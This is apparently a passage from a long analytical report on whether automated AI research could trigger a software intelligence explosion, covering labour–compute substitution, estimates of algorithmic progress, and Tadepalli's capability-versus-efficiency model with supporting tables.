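If a company with 1,000 normal researchers is balanced, s at Bob's company is about 0.98, and unlimited labour could speed the company up about 10,000-fold. The formula therefore works for Bob's company, but only if the user knows where real companies fall in this table.

The commenter thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if they lay in the middle. Compute for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the labour going into frontier research has grown by only three or four. With σ at 0.71, a company that was balanced in 2012 would now have an s of about 0.98, like Bob's. More chips would be nearly useless to it, yet AI companies spend billions on them. A low σ fits this history only if compute was such an extreme bottleneck in 2012 that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing.

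Davidson accepted that this counts against a low σ when the formula uses raw compute, and said it made him more confident that σ is above 0.83. But he defended his assumption about balance, arguing that neither input can be close to useless because companies pay very high salaries for top researchers and researchers keep asking for more compute. He also noted that the objection is much weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier experiments. That number has barely changed or has fallen, so the ratio of labour to experiments has changed far less than the ratio of labour to compute. Companies would also have to keep buying more compute just to run the same number of frontier experiments.

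The commenter's other example is a company whose staff think ten times slower than OpenAI's and are no better than its typical employee. If that company would be ten times slower than OpenAI, the commenter argues, then staff who were ten times faster and all as good as the best should make OpenAI at least ten times faster. But the slowdown and the speedup don't have to be equal. In a balanced company with σ at 0.71, a tenth of the labour makes research 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times faster. It would still be odd if the benefits of better researchers ran out just above the level that today's companies happen to have reached.

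### Research returns after allowing for compute

A shortage of compute can stop software progress from accelerating even if σ is 1. In that case, known as Cobb-Douglas, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if a × r is above 1, where a is labour's weight. OpenAI's spending gives a rough estimate of both a and r.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the method. A company that spends its research budget efficiently buys each input until an extra dollar spent on any of them brings the same benefit, so each input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula. While software progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

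In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a wider range of research costs, raises that share to about 75%. A middle value of two thirds leaves *a*, labor's share, at one third. After late 2022, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, so research input, weighted by these shares, grew about 3.2-fold. Software efficiency grew about threefold. The ratio of the logarithm of efficiency growth to that of input growth, *r*, is therefore 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, and *a* × *r* is only 0.32.

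If a = 1/3, each estimate of r falls to a third of its value, so acceleration would require an original estimate above 3. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, for example, would fall to 0.47.

The input growth rates agree well with other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, that the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. The growth of software efficiency is much less certain. The estimates they cite range from 1.5-fold to threefold a year for initial training alone, and from 3.5-fold to tenfold for all improvements together.

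Labour's weight is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. If all the rest had gone to research staff, compute's share would be 42% and labour's weight 0.58. The rest also paid for serving customers, so labour's true weight must be lower if spending is a good guide. But Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a tenth of the compute would cut the pace to 40% of its original level, which implies a weight of about 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour.

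The next table gives a × r for different combinations, with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute unchanged.

| Labour's weight, a | Software efficiency grows threefold a year | Software efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.34 |

The result stays below 1 unless both inputs are near the top of their ranges. Two omissions could raise it. First, OpenAI also benefits from outside research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly than its own, so dividing by OpenAI's growth alone understates r. Second, the calculation counts better software only as more AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of r because more efficient training also makes each AI researcher more capable. The same adjustment here raises the central result to 0.64, and the result for tenfold growth with the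 same labour weight to 1.33. The calculation therefore makes a software intelligence explosion look less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about recent progress without estimating σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r at about 1, they calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, that is only about 9% a point. If labour's weight is one third, the same gain raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point. They expect the gain from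 each point to grow as models improve, so the acceleration could still become self-sustaining.

### What growth in compute changes

Real companies keep adding chips, but steady exponential growth in compute doesn't help to meet the condition for a software intelligence explosion. Such growth is therefore no reason to think an explosion is more likely than calculations with fixed compute suggest.

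The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and software efficiency. An explosion requires that sum to keep rising. If physical compute triples every year, its growth rate is constant, so all the acceleration has to come from software. If software can accelerate indefinitely by itself, the explosion doesn't require the extra chips. Physical compute would help cause an explosion only if its growth rate kept rising, for example because AI was building chip factories ever faster.

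More experiment compute also speeds up software research, which complicates this a little. Under Cobb-Douglas, software progress accelerates temporarily. With the central estimates above (a at one third and r at 0.96), if AI did all the research and compute kept growing 3.7-fold a year, software efficiency growth would rise from threefold a year to about sixfold and then stay there, cutting the doubling time from about 7.6 months to 4.6. If compute stopped growing, each doubling would eventually take longer than the one before.

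The length of the gap between AC and TED-AI depends on how long doublings take. Compute growth can shorten a long gap by a year or more without making an explosion any more likely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Forethought are therefore right that more hardware makes fast progress more likely, if "fast" doesn't mean endlessly accelerating.

### Experiments that could measure σ

The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of compute and see how much they discover. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials to estimate σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to run a trial that randomised both labour and compute, though they noted that it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of human researchers would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would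 make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would reveal which input is scarcer today, but it would say little about σ. Small changes in labour have almost the same effect whatever σ is, as the formula shows for a company that starts out balanced:

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 33% faster | 38% faster | 41% faster |
| A tenth of the compute | 18% of normal pace | 24% | 32% |
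| A hundredth of the compute | 2% of normal pace | 4% | 10% |

No manager could reliably tell a 38% improvement from a 41% one, so a trial would have to change the ratio of labour to compute a great deal. Taking compute away is the cheap way to do that. A team with a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio of researchers to chips as a company with 100 times the labour. If the team still made a tenth of its normal progress, labour would be substituting for experiments about as well as it does in a Cobb-Douglas model. The AI safety researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland polled expected to keep 60% of their pace with a tenth of the compute. That slowdown is milder than any in the table, but nobody tested the estimate by cutting their compute.

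Such a trial would also have to test the teams' discoveries in large models, since an idea that works only in small ones wouldn't help a company reach TED-AI. Researchers have proposed separate experiments on how well improvements carry over from small training runs to large ones, which could show whether to count raw compute or frontier experiments as the input. One early result supports counting frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who argue that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

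## How much of AI progress has come from hardware and how much from algorithms

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on how fast software efficiency has grown, and published estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers can't observe the quality of algorithms directly, so they infer it from the training compute that models need to reach a fixed level of performance. This measure also captures improvements in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives data filtering as an example, so "algorithms" is a loose label for what is being measured.

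*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early estimate by Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, Hernandez and Brown thought that such figures might greatly understate progress because they miss new abilities. Getting from AC to TED-AI requires many new abilities, so forecasts of that gap have the same problem.

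### Estimates for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold gain each year. But training compute grew as algorithms improved, which makes their effects hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a later argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total gain by a factor of about ten.

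Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to separate the two. They first used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms and data. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough results, and their average k was 0.168. With that k, the b of the most capable models rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

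Taken separately, those three families give estimates of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold a year. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the highest estimate, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

A similar calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses METR's time horizons. With growth rates in logarithms, its central equation is:

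growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

The 0.454 figure comes from comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, and implies that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%. Time horizons grew faster than training compute alone would explain. If software accounts for the rest, efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

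Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts this into shares of the growth in time horizons. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for 46% of that growth (range 31% to 71%) and compute for the rest. On these figures, the time horizon doubles about every 6.6 months. If training compute stopped growing but software kept improving at the same rate, the time horizon would double every 14.5 months.

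The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

The next table applies Tadepalli's method to all five estimates, again assuming that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year.

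| Source | Evidence | Yearly efficiency gain | Software's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new designs trained at small scale, then extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 33% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 40% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizons | 3.5-fold | 46% |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 54% |
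| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16- to 60-fold | 65–73% |

Hardware and algorithms both contributed a lot to AI progress in every estimate. The estimates of yearly gains differ almost 30-fold, but software's share only ranges from a third to about three quarters.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Dividing progress into shares assumes that hardware and algorithms make separate contributions. The usual method takes capability to be A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and calculates A as whatever compute doesn't explain. The extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider replaces this with:

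capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 1.

| Change | Capability |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same algorithms | 10 |
| Same compute, algorithms ten times as good | 1 |
| Both | 100 |

The better algorithms would have produced no gain without the extra compute, but the usual method would attribute a tenfold gain to compute and another tenfold gain to algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues tested for a milder version of this effect. They trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with and without various innovations, and measured how much compute each version needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Combining the innovations with the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so estimates that combine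 the gains from individual innovations this way can be much too high.

Some advances were hard to test this way, including better datasets and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Even with other researchers' estimates for these included, the total gain at small scale stays below 100-fold. Earlier work estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

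Scale explains much of the difference. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Further extrapolation puts it at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and at least 352-fold at 2023 levels. A second advance also depends on scale. In 2022 researchers found that developers should increase model size and training data equally, whereas an earlier recipe had put too much of any extra compute into model size.

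| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | |

At a fixed 10^16 operations, by contrast, all these changes might give only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.3-fold a year over the same period. Chips following Moore's law would improve more, about 32-fold in a decade.

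*Algorithmic progress in language models* reported negligible improvements in how performance scales with compute. The direct comparisons are better evidence, but they rely on a long extrapolation because the largest model had 29 million parameters. An earlier version of that work estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust, since it holds even if the estimated difference between how LSTMs and Transformers scale changes by up to 25%.

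Some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is the growing benefit of a single invention as companies buy more chips. Whether there is any progress at all can even depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers because the newer design has the same advantage at every scale.

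Algorithmic progress could continue at a company with a fixed stock of chips. If the company already had 2023 levels of compute and then invented the Transformer, it would get the 352-fold gain at once. It would miss only the growth in that gain that comes from adding compute. To keep progressing, it would need new inventions of similar size, and the table contains just two scale-dependent advances in 11 years. Automated researchers might find such inventions faster than people did. They might also look for different kinds of inventions, since Cunningham and colleagues suggest that human researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to grow.

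The main difficulty could be recognising a good idea, because an algorithm that excels at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. If so, a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as reduce the benefit of each one.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of models to compare. Ho and colleagues' estimate rises from sixfold to ninefold a year if they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. As a commenter on the LessWrong version of the post pointed out, MIRI's much higher figure depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later developers could match those models with much less compute without having advanced the best algorithms very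 far. MIRI's estimate is therefore more useful for predicting how fast competitors catch up than how fast a leading company improves.

The estimates also measure different kinds of performance. Benchmarks and time horizons reflect what developers gain from later training, most of which is missed by measuring how accurately a model predicts text. That later training has become very important. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models also use far more inference compute, so counting only training compute means attributing gains to software that partly come from hardware.

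Training compute can be undercounted too. A small model trained on the output of a larger one looks efficient if nobody counts the larger model's compute. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded such models from their calculation.

Other accounting choices hide software progress. Engineers have to work hard to keep ever larger groups of ever faster chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if they succeed, the company seems to have more compute but no better algorithms.

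### Kaplan's statement on Claude's training

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used, but Anthropic released some information in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

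Overestimates of Claude's training compute bias estimates of algorithmic progress if the size of the error changes over time. If outsiders had always guessed twice the true amount, they would still get the growth rate of compute right. But if they started guessing twice the true amount only for the newest models, they would mistake some algorithmic progress for compute growth. In Ho and colleagues' framework, such a change within one year would make a 12-fold algorithmic gain look sixfold.

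Kaplan's figures on pretraining loss also suggest that larger pretraining runs explain little of the recent progress. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern.

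| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining but scored below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

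These figures rule out better pretraining as the main cause, but not all progress after pretraining comes from better algorithms. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, uses compute, and so does generating longer answers. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 operations is therefore stronger evidence that algorithms matter than the loss figures are.

Anthropic may also be unusual. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data, according to a separate IT之家 report. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

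### Compute as a source of algorithms

Kaplan's two claims are consistent if Anthropic needs a lot of compute to find the algorithms that make its training runs so efficient. If a company kept its training runs the same size for years, all of its progress would count as algorithmic in a calculation like the ones above, even if it found those algorithms only because it kept buying chips for experiments.

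The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic research. Algorithms can therefore receive 46% of the credit for longer time horizons even though growth in compute ultimately drives all of the progress. When human researchers are included as an input, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

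With OpenAI's projected spending, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, four years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay may be longer if extra training compute brings diminishing returns, and the Llama and Qwen models provide weak evidence that it does. A version of the model with diminishing returns delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. None of these versions includes research done by AI, so they don't estimate how much it could shorten the delays.

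Past growth rates can't show whether compute or labour drove software progress. Suppose OpenAI's software efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year while its compute grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. The implied returns to research are 0.96 if only experiment compute mattered and 1.5 if only staff did. If the company then automated research on a fixed stock of chips, software progress would steadily slow down in the first case and accelerate in the second.

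### What companies do with their compute

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are each estimated to use less than half of their research and development compute for final training runs. This suggests that they don't need compute mainly for those runs, since a company that did would presumably use most of its research compute on them. MiniMax and Z.ai have restricted access to advanced chips, so it seems that even companies short of compute don't use most of it for the final run.

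Anthropic's disclosures support the same conclusion. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This spending also covers serving customers, so we can't tell from it how much went to experiments.

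Anthropic has begun to publish some information on how it divides its research compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that safety work used 6% of that compute in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the portion that AI agents directed. A breakdown into experiments and final training runs would be much more useful for takeoff forecasts.

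The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments probably overstates how much went into looking for better algorithms. In a simple version of the time-horizon model, a company gets the most from its compute if the ratio of experiment compute to training compute equals the returns to research. With returns of about 0.95, it would divide its compute almost equally between the two. Using nine times as much compute for experiments as for training would make sense only if the returns were about nine, far above any estimate. Much of the 90% probably went to synthetic data and unreleased models.

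Some useful ideas require little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues innovations that developers used in open models. It estimates that developing FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central part of the Transformer, took about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took a negligible amount. Both are engineering improvements whose benefits are easy to see without a huge training run. They also mostly help companies use their chips better, so many estimates of algorithmic progress would not include them. They are weak evidence about how much compute it would take to find another Transformer.

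The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of progress with limited compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model despite export controls on the most advanced chips, and that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. That is equivalent to about 1,900 chips running for two months. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company can build a strong model without an enormous training run, but the chip-hour figure excludes earlier experiments.

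DeepSeek could also learn from its competitors. Once a leading company has shown that an approach works, others can skip many of the experiments that failed. A company that had just built the first AC would have fewer results to copy on the way to TED-AI, so it might need much more experiment compute than DeepSeek did to make the same progress.

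## Tadepalli's model: automated researchers also need compute to run

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, models the compute a company needs to run AI researchers. Tadepalli holds the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed, and asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating. The model leaves out training and experiment compute, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion that the model allows.

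Most takeoff models add all research labour together, which means that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all, however many copies a company runs.

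### Capability and efficiency

Capability, α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν (nu), is the research output per unit of compute used on those tasks. If an AI starts writing better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli's model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

Efficiency multiplied by the number of chips gives the AI labour available, measured in human researchers. Tadepalli calls this "effective compute", though the phrase usually refers to how capable a model the company can train.

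The model uses a CES function to combine the research tasks. Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, not how easily labour can replace experiments. Nobody has estimated it for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows *GATE*'s value of 0.61. The next table uses that value to show research output as a multiple of what the company's people could produce alone, assuming the company assigns people and AI to tasks as well as possible.

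| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 315 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

When AI labour is ten times human labour, going from 90% to 99% automation barely raises research output. At 90%, people concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those gets ten times its usual human input. AI labour is spread over the other 90%, giving each of those tasks about 11 times. Automating more tasks doesn't create more AI labour, so each automated task gets a little less. Beyond about 91% automation, people contribute more by helping with tasks that AI can already do. The company's total labour, 11 times its human labour, is then spread evenly over all its research, and further automation can't raise output.

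The 50% row shows the opposite problem. AI labour soon becomes so abundant that only the human tasks hold research back. The most the company can then achieve, relative to its people working alone, is:

ceiling = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and at σ = 0.67 it is the cube in Davidson's 2023 model.

A shortage of inference compute therefore slows research most late in the process, after AI has taken over most of the work. Starting from the first column, ten times as many chips would raise output by 27% at 50% automation, but about ninefold at 99%.

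### The two conditions for an explosion

When the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1%, AI labour rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). This smaller share raises the ceiling by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research output can grow only as fast as the slower of AI labour and the ceiling.

As in Jones's equation, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

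- Efficiency: λη > β. Each advance must add enough AI labour to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next one.
- Capability: λμ > (1−σ)β. Each advance must remove human tasks fast enough that they don't become the bottleneck.

If efficiency improves too slowly, the company has too few AI researchers to keep up as new ideas get harder to find, even if they can do nearly every task. If capability improves too slowly, it has plenty of AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to do the tasks they can't. Faster progress in efficiency can't make up for too little progress in capability, or vice versa.

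Dividing the conditions by β gives two returns, λη/β for efficiency and λμ/((1−σ)β) for capability, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the r of earlier models, applied to running AI instead of training it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, compute also limits the number of AI researchers, but experiments are a separate input.

### What past progress implies

Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logs) and research labour growth at about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

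Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the fall in the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science benchmark, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, including one for the small part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on inference efficiency. The mixture is meant to fix this problem, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also identifies.

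Tadepalli estimated capability returns from METR's time horizons, with a baseline value of 3.45. To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for the six inputs 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

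An explosion occurs in the 49% of draws where both conditions hold. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges simply cover the published evidence.

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

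The baseline is so close to the threshold that reasonable choices can reverse the result. Using only the inference prices raises the estimate of efficiency returns to 1.36. But those prices come from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022.

Tadepalli's choice to count only staff as research input has the opposite effect, and it matters more for the role of compute. Companies' experiment compute was growing even faster than their staff. Including it, with figures from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), raises input growth to 1.15 and lowers efficiency returns to 0.8.

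### From time horizons to the share of tasks

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share indirectly. Tadepalli assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a skilled person, and that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. The estimate also weights tasks by length, so a ten-hour task counts as ten hours of research.

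The final assumption is that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T hours falls in proportion to T^(−k). A larger k means that less of the work is in very long tasks. At the baseline k of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that people still do. The formula for capability returns is then:

capability returns = (k × s × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

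Here s is software's share of the growth in time horizons, 46%. The natural logarithm of the time horizon grows by 1.93 a year, based on METR's (2026) finding that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

The weakest input is k. Tadepalli fits it to only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's suite that people had completed and that took more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. METR had human times for just five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Real research projects can take months, and a sample without tasks that long makes very long work look rarer than it is, which pushes k up.

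The value of k depends on where the fit starts. Starting at two hours instead of four lowers k to 0.73, and starting at one hour lowers it to 0.52. With a true Pareto distribution, k would be about the same for every starting point. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs at a time.

| Change | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.45 |
| Time horizon doubles every 196 days, as over 2019–2025 | 2.3 |
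| Fit k to tasks over two hours | 1.9 |
| Fit k to tasks over one hour | 1.4 |
| σ = 0 | 1.3 |
| Fit k to tasks over one hour, and σ = 0 | 0.5 |

Each change alone leaves capability returns above 1, but some combinations bring them below 1. The baseline uses values of k and σ well above the middle of their ranges, which is why the median draw is only 2.01.

A task's length may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The measurements have also become less precise as models improve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI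 performance*).

For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested models on some less clear-cut research work, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If some tasks need judgement that AI lacks, a longer time horizon on coding tasks won't automate them. AI may also improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, capability returns would fall below 1 if the time horizon took more than about 15 months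 to double.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a more direct measure, though only for one company, by tracking the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

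Tadepalli's baseline implies that the share Claude didn't lead should have fallen from 99% to about 28% over those six months, but it fell only to 74%. That pace corresponds to capability returns of about 0.8 if the other inputs stay the same, and to a k of 0.3, which is below the range in the simulations. If a lower range for k is right, capability might fail more often than it does in the simulations, and efficiency would explain less of the uncertainty.

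Still, this is a rough test. A looser definition of automation would give a much higher automated share, since AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research, while a stricter one would give zero because no area was fully autonomous. Automation may also start slowly and then speed up, as the AI Futures Model assumes, in which case data from six early months would understate the later pace.

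### What this means for the takeoff interval

An even chance of sustained acceleration can't be converted into a number of years. Tadepalli estimates how the pace of progress changes but not the starting pace, because the calibration doesn't include how much AI labour companies have today. Forethought's simulation could give results in calendar time because Davidson and Houlden also estimated the initial speedup.

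Suppose efficiency is the limiting factor, λ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The next table shows how long five doublings would take across Tadepalli's 95% interval.

| Lower of the two returns | Explosion? | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | No | 29 years |
| 0.99 (median draw) | No | 2.5 years |
| 1.07 (baseline) | Yes | 2.3 years |
| 2.21 | Yes | 1.3 years |

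Moving from 0.99 to 1.07 crosses the threshold for an explosion but saves only about three months, so whether an explosion occurs makes little difference to a takeoff interval of this length. Doubling the number of chips that run AI researchers would save more time, because once AI does nearly all the research, it would halve every figure in the last column.

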